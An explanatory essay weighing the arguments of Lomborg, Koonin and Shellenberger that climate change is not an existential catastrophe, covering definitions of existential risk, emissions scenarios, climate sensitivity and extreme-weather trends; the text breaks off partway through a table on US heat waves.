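# Arguments that climate change is not an existential catastrophe: Lomborg, Koonin and Shellenberger

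## The three authors, their claim, and what counts as existential

Human activity, mostly the burning of coal, oil and gas, is warming the Earth. Many politicians and campaigners call this warming an existential threat, which in the strictest sense means that it could end the human species or its civilisation. The Danish political scientist Bjorn Lomborg, the American physicist Steven Koonin and the American environmental activist Michael Shellenberger are among the best-known critics of that description. All three accept that the planet is warming and that people contribute to it, but they deny that the result will be anything like the end of the world.

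People debating climate change often conflate whether it could end civilisation with how much is worth spending to limit it. Someone who is sure humanity will survive can still want steep cuts in emissions, because climate change could do great harm without causing extinction.

### Warming and the IPCC

Sunlight heats the Earth's surface, and the surface sheds that heat as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane and a few other gases let most sunlight through but absorb infrared and radiate it in all directions, including back down. This is the greenhouse effect, and without it the average surface temperature would be about 33°C lower. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes to space. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it gives off and warms until the two balance again. Carbon dioxide's concentration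 was about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and is now above 425.

The long-term average temperature is roughly 1.4°C above its 1850–1900 level, and 2024 was the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Koonin likes to express such changes as percentages. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, he described human influence as a 1% effect on the flow of radiation through the atmosphere, and compared it with a warming of three degrees on a surface at about 300 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). He concluded that scientists must understand the climate to within 1% before they can predict its response. This is a fair point about the difficulty of prediction, but such percentages are a poor guide to harm, since the last ice age, about 6°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, was a change of only 2% on the same scale.

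The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the UN body that assesses climate research. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Scientists nominated by governments spend six or seven years reviewing the published literature, then issue reports that run to thousands of pages, each with a short summary for policymakers that governments approve line by line. Koonin thinks the reports are mostly sound and that the problems start with the summary. Under the IPCC's procedures, scientists draft the summary and governments then negotiate the wording with them, so Koonin was wrong when he said in the interview that governments write the first draft.

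All three authors cite the IPCC in support of their arguments. Lomborg turns to its data first, Koonin draws heavily on its assessments, and Shellenberger lists it among his sources. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to interpret documents that both sides accept.

### Lomborg, Koonin and Shellenberger

Lomborg earned a doctorate in game theory at the University of Copenhagen and taught political science at Aarhus. Olsen and Andersen (2025), in *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics*, trace his views to 1997, when he came across a magazine interview with Julian Simon, an American economist who believed that human ingenuity overcomes every shortage. Lomborg, by his own account an old Greenpeace member, formed a study group with his best students to prove Simon wrong but came away largely persuaded. This led to *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), a best seller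 that many scientists attacked. Critics pointed out that he had no training in environmental science, and a Danish committee on scientific dishonesty ruled against the book. The Danish science ministry set that ruling aside in December 2003 because the committee had not documented its charges.

He now runs the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks policies by the good they do per dollar, and he treats climate change as one claim on a limited budget. He makes his case mainly in the book *False Alarm* (2020) and a long journal article, *Welfare in the 21st century* (Lomborg, 2020). The article accepts that warming is man-made and on balance harmful, and puts the damage from doing nothing at the equivalent of 3.6% of global output. It calls talk of collapsing societies and human extinction almost entirely unwarranted. *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat* (Lomborg, 2024),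 an essay for the Hoover Institution, says more bluntly that climate change is "not by any means an existential threat". Most recently, Gill and Lomborg (2026) argue in *The Rich World's Climate Distraction* that wealthy countries and development institutions have put climate policy ahead of cheaper and more urgent help for the poor.

Koonin has the strongest scientific credentials of the three, though his early research was in nuclear physics. According to the Hoover Institution, where he is now a fellow, he holds a doctorate in theoretical physics from MIT, taught at Caltech for almost thirty years and was its provost for nine. He then spent five years as chief scientist of the oil company BP, working on renewable energy, and was undersecretary for science in President Obama's Department of Energy from 2009 to 2011. In 2025 the department published a disputed climate report that he wrote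 with four others.

Koonin (2021), in *Unsettled*, dates his doubts to January 2014, when he convened a workshop for the American Physical Society at which six climate experts and six physicists spent a day testing the state of the science. He writes that he left "shaken" by how immature the field was. The book's introduction makes the claims he is usually cited for: humans have had no detectable influence on hurricanes over the past century, Greenland is losing ice no faster now than eighty years ago, and man-made climate change will have a minimal net effect on the economy until at least 2100. The economist Gary Yohe, a long-serving IPCC author, replied in Scientific American's *A New Book Manages to Get Climate Science Badly Wrong* that the economic claim was unsupportable without qualification, because the available estimates of total damage leave so much out.

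Two of Koonin's claims are also in tension. He holds that the science cannot yet make useful projections of the climate over the coming decades, but he also projects that the economic effect will be minimal. If the science is as uncertain as he thinks, bad outcomes are possible as well as mild ones.

Shellenberger studied anthropology, has campaigned for nuclear power for years, and founded and runs the non-profit Environmental Progress. He is an ecomodernist, one of a group who hold that cheap energy and intensive farming can both end poverty and spare nature. His book *Apocalypse Never* appeared in June 2020. An excerpt, *Why I Believe Climate Change Is Not the End of the World*, describes the eastern Congo, where 98% of people cook mainly with wood and charcoal, rain floods homes because nobody has built drains, and war and disease have killed millions. Shellenberger suggests that anyone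 who wants to see the end of the world should go to a place like that, and that poverty and bad government explain conditions there far better than climate does.

The three men agree less than they appear to. Lomborg accepts the IPCC's physical science. Koonin grants that carbon dioxide has a warming influence but stresses that the globe has been warming for four centuries. Ward (2021), reviewing *Unsettled* for the London School of Economics, objects that Koonin leaves room for natural variability as the cause of recent warming. The IPCC's sixth assessment attributes essentially all of the warming since 1850–1900 to people. The three also rely on different evidence. Lomborg takes his figures from models that combine the climate and the economy, while Koonin argues that climate models are unfit for projecting the future. A reader who accepts Koonin's view of the models therefore has much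 less reason to trust Lomborg's percentages, even though Lomborg's praise for *Unsettled* appears in its opening pages.

### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions require a permanent loss to humanity as a whole. An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction, or a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers, and many terrible events do not qualify.

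| Grade of harm | Who suffers | Can humanity recover? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | All of humanity | No | Human extinction |
| Global catastrophe | A large share of humanity, often 10% or more | Yes | A war or pandemic that kills a billion people |
| Regional collapse | One state or part of the world | Yes, though the society itself may not | The end of the Khmer Empire |
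| Severe harm | Many people, in societies that go on working | Yes | The European heatwave of 2003 |

If the sea made an atoll state uninhabitable, the loss would be existential for that state but not for the human species. The people of Tuvalu, for example, would permanently lose their country as a place to live. But the four states that consist almost entirely of atolls (the Maldives, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and Tuvalu) have about 700,000 inhabitants in total, fewer than one in ten thousand of the people alive.

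A billion deaths followed by recovery would be the worst disaster in history, killing about 12% of the world's population, but it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. People sometimes find this distinction repugnant because it seems to make light of the dead. The definition is meant to identify losses that no later generation can repair, and it implies nothing about how hard we should work to prevent other losses.

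Permanently slower growth is the hardest case. Suppose warming cut the growth of income per person from 2% to 1.5% a year forever. After eighty years, people would be 3.3 times as rich as today instead of 4.9 times, or about a third poorer, and they would reach the higher level some 26 years late. That would be an enormous loss, many times larger than Lomborg's estimate, but a delay does not destroy anyone's potential.

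A complete halt is harder to classify. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, points out that Bostrom later tied the definition to "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, in space as well as on Earth. On that reading, a world that levelled off in comfort and stayed there would have suffered an existential catastrophe, which Kemp takes as proof that the definition rests on one peculiar vision of the future. Kemp also criticises Ord, who proposes that humanity reduce the risks now and work out its potential later, in a very long worldwide discussion. Kemp objects that nobody can measure a threat to something they have yet to define.

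These are good objections to the words "potential" and "maturity". They matter less here, because Lomborg, Koonin, Shellenberger and their critics are arguing about extinction and lasting collapse, which are existential on anyone's definition. Kemp's more damaging point is that no single hazard is an existential risk by itself. Past societies fell through a mixture of shocks, weaknesses and bad responses, and he expects human extinction to happen the same way, with climate change as one driver among several. He therefore considers the question "Is climate change an existential threat?" misleading. A better question is how much warming adds to the overall chance of extinction, and evidence about the direct damage from heat or floods is only part of the answer.

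People in politics use "existential" much more loosely. Koonin quotes the phrase "existential threat to humanity" as the Biden administration's reason for proposing to spend almost two trillion dollars. When the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez drew criticism in 2019 for saying that the world would end in twelve years, her spokesperson answered that people could "quibble about the phraseology, whether it's existential or cataclysmic". Used like this, the word means roughly "extremely serious". Researchers use it loosely too, and Kemp found peer-reviewed papers that call warming an existential threat without defining the term.

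Much of the public seems to take the phrase literally. Lomborg opens his 2024 essay with a survey in which about 60% of people in rich countries thought unmitigated climate change was likely or very likely to end humanity. He gives no date for this, so the figure does not show how many people expect it within their own or their children's lifetimes.

### The argument in steps

None of the three sets out the case as a list. Put together in its strongest form, it has six premises.

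1. Warming this century will be moderate. Koonin objects to researchers who treat RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario, as the world's normal course. Lomborg needs this premise least, since his 2020 totals already assume 4.1°C by 2100 in the absence of climate policy.
2. The record shows falling harm. Deaths from floods, droughts and storms have dropped steeply over the past century, while the planet warmed and its population quadrupled.
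3. Adaptation works. The Dutch grew rich on land below sea level, and Lomborg notes that the most frightening flood forecasts assume that no country ever raises its dikes.
4. The remaining damage will amount to a few percent of economic output.
5. Growth will outstrip that damage. "Overall, we will be better off even with global warming," Lomborg said in a lecture at the Hoover Institution. He meant better off than people are today, and not better off than they would be without the warming.
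6. The worst cases are too unlikely to matter, or too slow. Shellenberger argues that even if the IPCC has badly underestimated the rise of the seas, they will probably rise slowly enough for societies to adjust.

Together, these premises lead to the conclusion that climate change is not an existential catastrophe in the making. The premises about moderate warming, falling death tolls, modest damage and strong growth describe the expected course of events, but hardly anyone expects extinction. People who worry about existential risk worry about the small chance that things go very differently. The argument against that chance rests mainly on the premise about worst cases, with some support from adaptation, and the three authors offer less data for that premise than for any other.

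Lomborg draws a second conclusion, that deep cuts in emissions cost more than they save. He calculates that the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which countries pledge to limit their emissions, will cost several times what it is worth. This conclusion depends on further assumptions about the price of clean energy and how to weigh future losses against present ones. It is also narrower than it sounds, because he supports a slowly rising carbon tax and a fivefold increase in spending on green research. Koonin writes that he has no informed opinion on the fiscal merits of programmes such as the Green New Deal, the American plan to tackle climate change and inequality together. Shellenberger wants to cut emissions, chiefly with nuclear power. Even if Lomborg is wrong about the economics, it does not follow that climate change endangers civilisation.

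### Whether the three are attacking a straw man

Critics often complain that the three have chosen an easy target, since few climate scientists predict human extinction. The complaint came up most clearly over "On Behalf Of Environmentalists, I Apologize For The Climate Scare", an article Shellenberger published in *Forbes* on 28 June 2020 to promote his book. It listed twelve "facts few people know", including that climate change is not making natural disasters worse and that fires have declined by 25% around the world since 2003. *Forbes* took the article down within a day under its rules against self-promotion, but it was already spreading widely. Shellenberger called the removal censorship.

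Seven experts reviewed the piece for Climate Feedback, a fact-checking project that asks scientists to annotate news articles, and rated its credibility low, according to Science Feedback's *Article by Michael Shellenberger mixes accurate and inaccurate claims*. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist who leads climate research at the payments company Stripe, wrote that it is useful to push back against talk of human extinction, but that doing so "by inaccurately downplaying real climate risks" is counterproductive. He cited evidence that links warming to extreme heat, drought and heavy rain. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, called the sentence about disasters "patently false", although Shellenberger's book quotes him as saying, "I don't have much patience for the apocalypse criers."

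The other five reviewers focused on specific claims about fires, storms, rising seas and species loss, and did not discuss whether humans might die out. So the review is good evidence that Shellenberger misstated the science in several places, but it isn't a survey of scientists' views on human extinction.

Shellenberger answered that the fact-checkers had attacked implications he never stated and had ignored the fuller argument in his book. This is only partly convincing. Snopes' *Shellenberger's Optimistic, Viral Take on Climate Future Challenged by Scientists He Cites* (2020) reports that, when pressed on the fire statistic, which mostly reflects farmers setting fewer fires to clear land, he said he was "absolutely not" linking it to climate change. Reminded that he had put it on a list of facts that would sound like climate denial, he conceded that readers could take it that way.

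His better answer to the charge of attacking a straw man is to name people who made the claim. Besides Ocasio-Cortez's twelve years, he quotes the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, who warned in 2019 of a chain reaction around 2030 that would "most likely lead to the end of our civilisation as we know it". The American campaigner Bill McKibben said the aim now was to avoid wiping out civilisations, and that the world was on course to fail. Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, predicted the slaughter and starvation of six billion people this century. A BBC interviewer asked Myles Allen, a climate scientist and IPCC author, whether he would stand by that number, and Allen said no. He added that it was harder to predict the risk from how people would respond to a changed climate.

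Koonin cites more senior officials. John Kerry, then President Biden's climate envoy, told the UN Security Council in 2021 that the world was marching into something like a "mutual suicide pact", and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has spoken of a "highway to climate hell". Koonin calls such statements preposterous and says climate scientists are negligent for not challenging them. The negligence charge is too sweeping. Shellenberger himself reports that a journalist rang several climate scientists the day after Ocasio-Cortez's remark. Gavin Schmidt of NASA dismissed all such deadlines with an expletive, and Andrea Dutton of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that the media had completely mischaracterised the IPCC's 2018 report. The report had said that emissions needed to fall 45% by 2030 for a good chance of holding warming to 1.5°C, not that the world would end otherwise.

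Prominent people have made the claim that the three authors attack, and if Lomborg's survey is right, most people in rich countries believe it. Refuting it is worthwhile but does not answer more careful opponents such as Kemp, who says nobody knows whether ecological breakdown could spiral into extinction. He is scornful of those who think they do know, including Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000. Kemp also gives a reason to be wary of the reassurance that all three authors take from the IPCC, which is that the panel has never directly assessed the question. More than 60% of the IPCC authors who answered a survey by the journal *Nature* expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100, yet fewer than a tenth of the temperature rises mentioned in the panel's reports are that high.

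## How much warming is plausible

The premise that warming this century will be moderate starts from the claim that scientists' projections are too high. The 2025 Department of Energy report that Koonin co-wrote argues that the projections exaggerate future warming because they use overly sensitive climate models and implausibly high emissions scenarios. In 2026 the researchers who design the scenarios dropped the highest one, so Koonin has largely won the argument about emissions, but his case against the models is weaker.

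### From emissions to temperature

To project the temperature in 2100, researchers start with an emissions scenario, an assumed path of future emissions and not a forecast. They build it with integrated assessment models, which simulate how population, income, technology and policy shape energy use. They then work out how much of the emitted carbon dioxide stays in the air. Oceans, plants and soils currently absorb about half of it, but may absorb a smaller share as the planet warms. Finally, they estimate how strongly the temperature responds to the carbon dioxide that remains.

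Scientists summarise that response as climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. A doubling adds about 4 watts of heating to every square metre of the Earth, and the planet then warms until it sheds 4 watts more than before. So:

climate sensitivity = 4 ÷ (extra watts shed per square metre for each degree of warming)

If the planet sheds an extra 1.33 watts for each degree, the sensitivity is 3°C. Clouds make the number of watts hard to estimate. If it is a third of a watt higher, the sensitivity drops by 0.6°C, to 2.4°C, but if it is a third of a watt lower, the sensitivity rises by 1°C, to 4°C. This is one reason estimates of future warming tend to extend further above the central figure than below it.

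### RCP8.5 and its retirement

Modellers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as the highest of four standard scenarios. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, which is roughly what two doublings of carbon dioxide would cause. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) reports that global emissions had just grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, so a future of ever more coal did not look absurd. The designers assumed no climate policy and chose a scenario near the 90th percentile of those without it. In that scenario, coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster) notes that people would even be turning coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short.

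Many researchers nevertheless called this scenario "business as usual", as if it would happen unless governments acted. Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch scientist who has long helped design such scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that the label was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had "never been a likely outcome". Hausfather and his co-authors blame poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The label also seemed to fit for a while. In Inside Climate News' *The Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming Tracks Closely With Actual Emissions*, Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project attributes this to China's coal boom. Emissions growth has since flattened, and for the past decade the world has stayed closer to RCP4.5, a much lower path.

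The mistake made it easy for readers to take studies of floods or failed harvests under RCP8.5 as showing what to expect if nothing were done. Those studies describe a world almost 5°C warmer by 2100.

Objections to such scenarios are older than RCP8.5. Jesse Ausubel, an American environmental scientist, reviewed the IPCC's first report in 1990 and called its business-as-usual scenario "Brezhnevite" because it reversed a long decline in the carbon released per unit of energy. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. Writing in *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Schwalm and co-authors disagreed that year, replying that RCP8.5 matched emissions up to that point better than the other RCP scenarios did, as Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*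 recounts. By 2022 the IPCC was warning that high-end scenarios are useful for exploring high-end risks but should not be presented as business as usual.

In April 2026, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill et al., 2026) formally dropped emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, from the scenarios that will feed the next round of climate models and, through them, the IPCC's seventh assessment. It judged that such emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. In May, President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, since it neither designs nor retires scenarios.

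### The 2026 scenarios

The full emissions data came out on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, using 841 versions with different climate sensitivities and carbon cycles. The table gives six of the results.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, with 5–95% range (°C) |
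|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (retired) | No climate policy, very heavy coal use | about 7,600 | 4.7 (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Governments roll back current policies | about 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | about 2,810 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-low | As Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | about 1,760 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Strong policy keeps warming below 2°C | about 670 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
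| Very low | As close to 1.5°C as is still plausible | about 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

Van Vuuren and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios. They call plausibility a subjective judgement and accept that the real future may fall outside their range. They also assume that climate change does no damage to the economies that produce the emissions. This assumption matters most in the High scenario, where the damage would be greatest.

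Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who campaigned against RCP8.5 for years, thinks the new set of scenarios is a great improvement but still leans high. In Pielke (2026), *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, he accepts the High scenario's coal use, which ends the century at 1.5 times today's level, as extreme but plausible. He objects that after 2050 the long decline in carbon per unit of energy stops and reverses slightly. By 2100, the scenario has about a quarter more carbon per unit of energy than it would if the trend since 1900 continued.

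*Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke 2026) selects, from more than 1,300 published scenarios, those whose emissions growth from 2005 to 2050 matches the record so far and the International Energy Agency's outlook. Their median warming in 2100 is 2.1°C. That figure depends on the agency's assumption that today's policies will cut emissions by about 1% a year. If emissions instead stay near their present level, Pielke's median rises to 2.7°C. This is only 0.2°C below Hausfather's figure for the Medium scenario, so the two men largely agree on the likeliest warming by 2100 despite their fierce public arguments.

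SSP5-8.5 and current policy are about 1.7°C apart, but Hausfather credits only around 0.7°C of that to clean energy and climate policy. The world was probably never heading for the worst case, so a typical scenario without new climate policy is a fairer comparison. Hausfather and colleagues found that such scenarios in the IPCC's database average about 3.5°C in 2100, which is 0.7°C more than the 2.8°C from the provisional version of Medium that they used in May. The remaining 1°C is the gap between the worst case and a typical scenario, so it isn't a result of clean energy or climate policy.

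This is a rough estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policies. But the 3.5°C starting point is close to what the International Energy Agency (3.5°C) and the research group Climate Action Tracker (3.6°C) projected before the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker's figure has since dropped to 2.6°C, which would put the progress nearer 1°C.

### How far this vindicates the three

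Koonin was right that many alarming studies used a scenario, RCP8.5, that nobody should have treated as the expected future. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the report he co-wrote explained that both the academic literature and the media had come to treat a "low-probability high emissions scenario" as business as usual. Van Vuuren gives almost the same account. But much of the criticism that discredited RCP8.5 came from energy and climate researchers writing in scientific journals, so the episode is weak evidence that the field cannot correct itself, though it does suggest that the correction took far too long.

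The 4.1°C of warming that Lomborg uses for his totals, and even the 3.75°C that he calls "optimal", are above the central estimate for the High scenario. If the rest of his model is sound, he has overstated the damage from doing nothing, and the lower estimate strengthens his case.

All three gain more from the change at the top of the range. Someone worried about civilisation cares less about the central estimate than about the risk that emissions are high and the climate also proves sensitive. The 95th percentile for warming in 2100 was 6.2°C under SSP5-8.5 and is 4.4°C under the High scenario. Much of the frightening literature on the end of this century concerns temperatures between those two figures.

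Moderate warming is still not certain. If policies stay as they were in 2025, Hausfather finds about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100. At the low end, no scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout. Hausfather and his co-authors add that the IPCC's latest assessment found greater risks at any given level of warming than earlier ones had, so expected harm has not fallen in line with expected temperature. Some of the improvement also came from policy. Solar power became cheap through decades of research, which Lomborg favours, but also through German and Japanese subsidies and huge Chinese investment.

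### Koonin's case against the models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Shortform's *Steven E. Koonin's Unsettled* lists three complaints Koonin makes about this method: the boxes are too big, scientists lack data on a simulation's starting conditions, and they tune the results.

The complaints about boxes and tuning are connected. A box is much larger than a cloud, so modellers represent clouds with simplified formulas and adjust the numbers in them until the model behaves realistically. Koonin writes in an essay for the Swiss magazine Schweizer Monat that scientists at Germany's Max Planck Institute changed one number, related to rising air, by a factor of ten because the original value had produced twice the observed warming. He accepts that tuning is necessary but warns that too much of it "risks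 cooking the books". This is a good criticism, because modellers who have adjusted a model to match past warming can't then offer the match as proof that the model works.

The complaint about starting conditions is less persuasive. May (2021), a sceptical blogger, quotes Koonin's remark in *Unsettled* that it is "just a fantasy" to think a computer could take in the present state of the air and oceans and accurately predict the climate decades ahead, given that weather forecasts are good for only about two weeks. A weather forecast depends on the exact state of the atmosphere today, whereas the average climate of the 2080s depends mainly on how much energy the planet takes in and gives off. Similarly, a forecaster in London who can't predict rain on 10 July still knows that July will be warmer than January. Starting conditions do limit what anyone can predict about a particular region over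 the next few years.

Koonin also objects in his book that scientists average models that "disagree wildly with each other" (quoted in Goodreads' *Unsettled Quotes*). According to Public Discourse's review, the average surface temperature differs by about 3°C from model to model, three times the warming of the twentieth century. That spread is embarrassing, but scientists measure warming in each model from that model's own starting temperature, so being 1°C too cold throughout does not make a model underestimate warming by 1°C.

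Koonin also charges that the models cannot accurately describe the past. The Hoover Institution's summary of his book points out that temperatures fell from 1940 to 1970 while emissions soared. Sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight, is a large part of the usual explanation. It rose quickly in the middle of the century and peaked in the 1970s. But pollution also lends Koonin's charge some support. As Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, a model with high sensitivity and strong cooling from pollution can produce much the same past warming as a model with low sensitivity and weak cooling. The two diverge as the air gets cleaner.

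Some climate models do project too much warming. Of those used in the IPCC's sixth assessment, several project more than 3°C of warming by mid-century, more than twice the warming so far, even under a scenario close to current policy. Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller at the German Aerospace Center, told Carbon Brief that the IPCC had compared the models with observed warming and used that comparison, along with theory and measurements, in its projections. The panel's main temperature figures are therefore not a plain average of the models. Koonin's criticism still applies to studies of crops, floods or heat that use the raw output of every model, or only of those that project too much warming.

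### Recent evidence on climate sensitivity

The IPCC puts climate sensitivity at about 3°C, and very likely between 2°C and 5°C. It bases this range on measurements since the nineteenth century, evidence from ancient climates and the physics of processes such as cloud formation, rather than taking it directly from the results of climate models. The Department of Energy report supports a lower figure. According to *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025), a blog post that quotes the passage, the report relies on a 2022 paper by the independent researcher Nic Lewis, who criticised the methods and data behind the IPCC's range and estimated sensitivity at 2.2°C, with a 5–95% range of 1.6–3.2°C.

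The best recent evidence for moderate warming comes from the Pliocene, a warm period about three million years ago when the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as today. According to new reconstructions, it was about 4°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, a degree more than scientists had thought. On its own, that would imply a climate sensitivity of nearly 5°C. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, put the reconstructed pattern of ocean temperatures into five atmospheric models to see what had amplified the warmth. Smaller ice sheets and different land and vegetation had heated the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic especially strongly, which reduced the low cloud there and let in more sunlight.

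Carbon dioxide alone does not warm the oceans in that pattern, so it accounts for less of the Pliocene's heat. After a similar correction for the last ice age, the team put sensitivity at 2.8°C, with a 90% range of 2.1–4.0°C. Under the scenario close to current policy, this gives 2.5°C of warming late in the century and lowers the top of the range from 3.5°C to 3.2°C. The result depends on a statistical starting assumption, and a different one moves the upper limit for sensitivity back up to 4.6°C. The team also assumes that the ice sheets survive the century, and warns that losing the West Antarctic sheet could cause the same kind of amplification.

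Boardman and co-authors compared 31 models with observed warming since 1975 to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The transient response is lower than the full sensitivity because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm fully. Their estimate was 1.81°C, with a range of 1.28–2.33°C. Including the record years of 2023 and 2024 raised it only slightly, and most of the hot models still warmed too fast to match the observations.

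Other evidence suggests that climate sensitivity is higher. The Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it emits, averaged 0.79 watts per square metre in 2006–18 and 1.12 in 2013–25. Carbon Brief's *Guest post* on these figures reports that the imbalance has recently grown faster than climate models projected. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance*, found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce the trend that satellites have measured since 2001. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, concluded from satellite observations that clouds amplify warming. All three of their methods raised the estimate of sensitivity, though the method that used the most evidence raised it the least. James Hansen, formerly of NASA,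 argues for a sensitivity of 4.5°C.

The evidence doesn't justify choosing a single estimate from this list, but the IPCC's 3°C, which is also the middle value in Hausfather's 841 model versions, still looks like a sensible centre. Lewis's 2.2°C is only just inside the range that Cooper and co-authors give, and the satellite trend counts against it. Hansen's 4.5°C is above that range and hard to reconcile with the warming since 1975. If the Pliocene result holds up, the upper ends of the ranges in the table are too high, but the satellite and cloud results suggest that the central figures are a little low.

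### After 2100

Most of these numbers stop at 2100, largely because modellers have traditionally stopped there, but the planet will keep warming as long as people emit more carbon dioxide than they remove. Hausfather projects that if policies stay at 2025 levels, warming will pass 3°C around 2110 and have a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. That chance would eventually rise to about half if emissions continued after 2150. In the High scenario, he puts the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 at around 60%, and the chance of exceeding 5°C at around 20%.

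Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells used the one-in-four figure in a *New York Times* article in September 2026, arguing that the warming people once associated with the worst case "remains very much on the table". Pielke replied the next day in *Fool Us Once* (Pielke 2026), calling this a Trojan Horse for RCP8.5. Integrated assessment models produced the new scenarios only to 2100. The designers then used simple rules to extend the emissions to 2500 so that scientists could study slow processes such as melting ice sheets. They wrote that these extensions are "decoupled" from the economic models because society is too unpredictable over such periods. Pielke concludes that the extensions are not plausible futures and cannot support a forecast. He also calculates that total carbon dioxide emissions in the High scenario by 2150 are about the same as in RCP8.5 by 2100, so similar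 temperatures are unsurprising.

Hausfather argues for using the extensions because 2100 is no longer far away. Children born in the coming decades could be alive in 2150, and stopping at 2100 leaves out warming they would face under present policies. The extension of Medium is not outlandish, since by Pielke's count it adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2100 and 2150, or 26 billion a year, about two-thirds of what the world emits now. Researchers at MIT also publish projections to 2150.

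Pielke is right that the odds describe how the climate might respond if emissions follow a given path. Nobody has estimated the chance that governments will leave their policies alone for 125 years, and Hausfather himself writes that there is no reason to expect current policies to stay unchanged. But an assessment of catastrophe still can't stop at 2100, because a collapse in 2140 would be just as permanent as one in 2090. The one-in-four figure is a fair warning of what could happen if the world never gets emissions close to zero, but it should not be quoted as the probability of 4°C.

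## Whether extreme weather is getting worse

Lomborg, Koonin and Shellenberger all argue that decades of warming have mostly not shown up in records of extreme weather. Koonin puts this most carefully, writing in *Unsettled* that "most extreme weather events show no long-term trends" that anyone can attribute to human influence (the line is reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). If "most" counts hail and dust storms the same as heat waves, his claim can be true even while some of the deadliest types of weather get worse. Death tolls are a separate matter because they also depend on wealth, warnings and building standards.

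### Detection, attribution and confidence

Detecting a trend means showing that the weather has changed by more than chance would explain. The IPCC's definition requires that the probability that natural variation alone produced the change be small, for example below 10%. Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the Department of Energy report that Koonin co-wrote.

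Attribution studies estimate how much each cause contributed to a change or event. Researchers usually run climate models with and without human emissions and compare the results with what happened. According to NOAA (2025), the US weather and oceans agency, confidence in such studies is greater when past observations also show a detectable trend in that type of event. Where records are short, researchers can also draw on physics. Saturated air holds about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, so a storm of a given strength should drop more rain.

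The IPCC grades its findings on two scales. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Low", "medium" and "high confidence" describe how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Low confidence in a trend therefore means that scientists can't tell whether there is one, not that they found no change. Much of the argument over Koonin's claims depends on this difference.

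### Heat waves in the United States

Koonin told viewers of PragerU, an American conservative video channel, that government reports clearly state that US heat waves are no more common now than in 1900. Science Feedback's *PragerU video on climate change repeats a range of misleading claims* quotes several scientists who call this misleading or wrong. But Koonin's claim does have a source in the Fourth National Climate Assessment, a review required by US law, which found in 2017 that heat waves became more frequent until the mid-1930s, much rarer until the mid-1960s, and more frequent again after that. Christy and colleagues extended the record to 2024 using 1,211 weather stations and found no overall increase since 1899.

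Other choices of place, period and measure give different answers:

| Measure | Place | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hot spells of at least six days | Contiguous US | 1899–2024 | No increase, with a peak in the 1930s |
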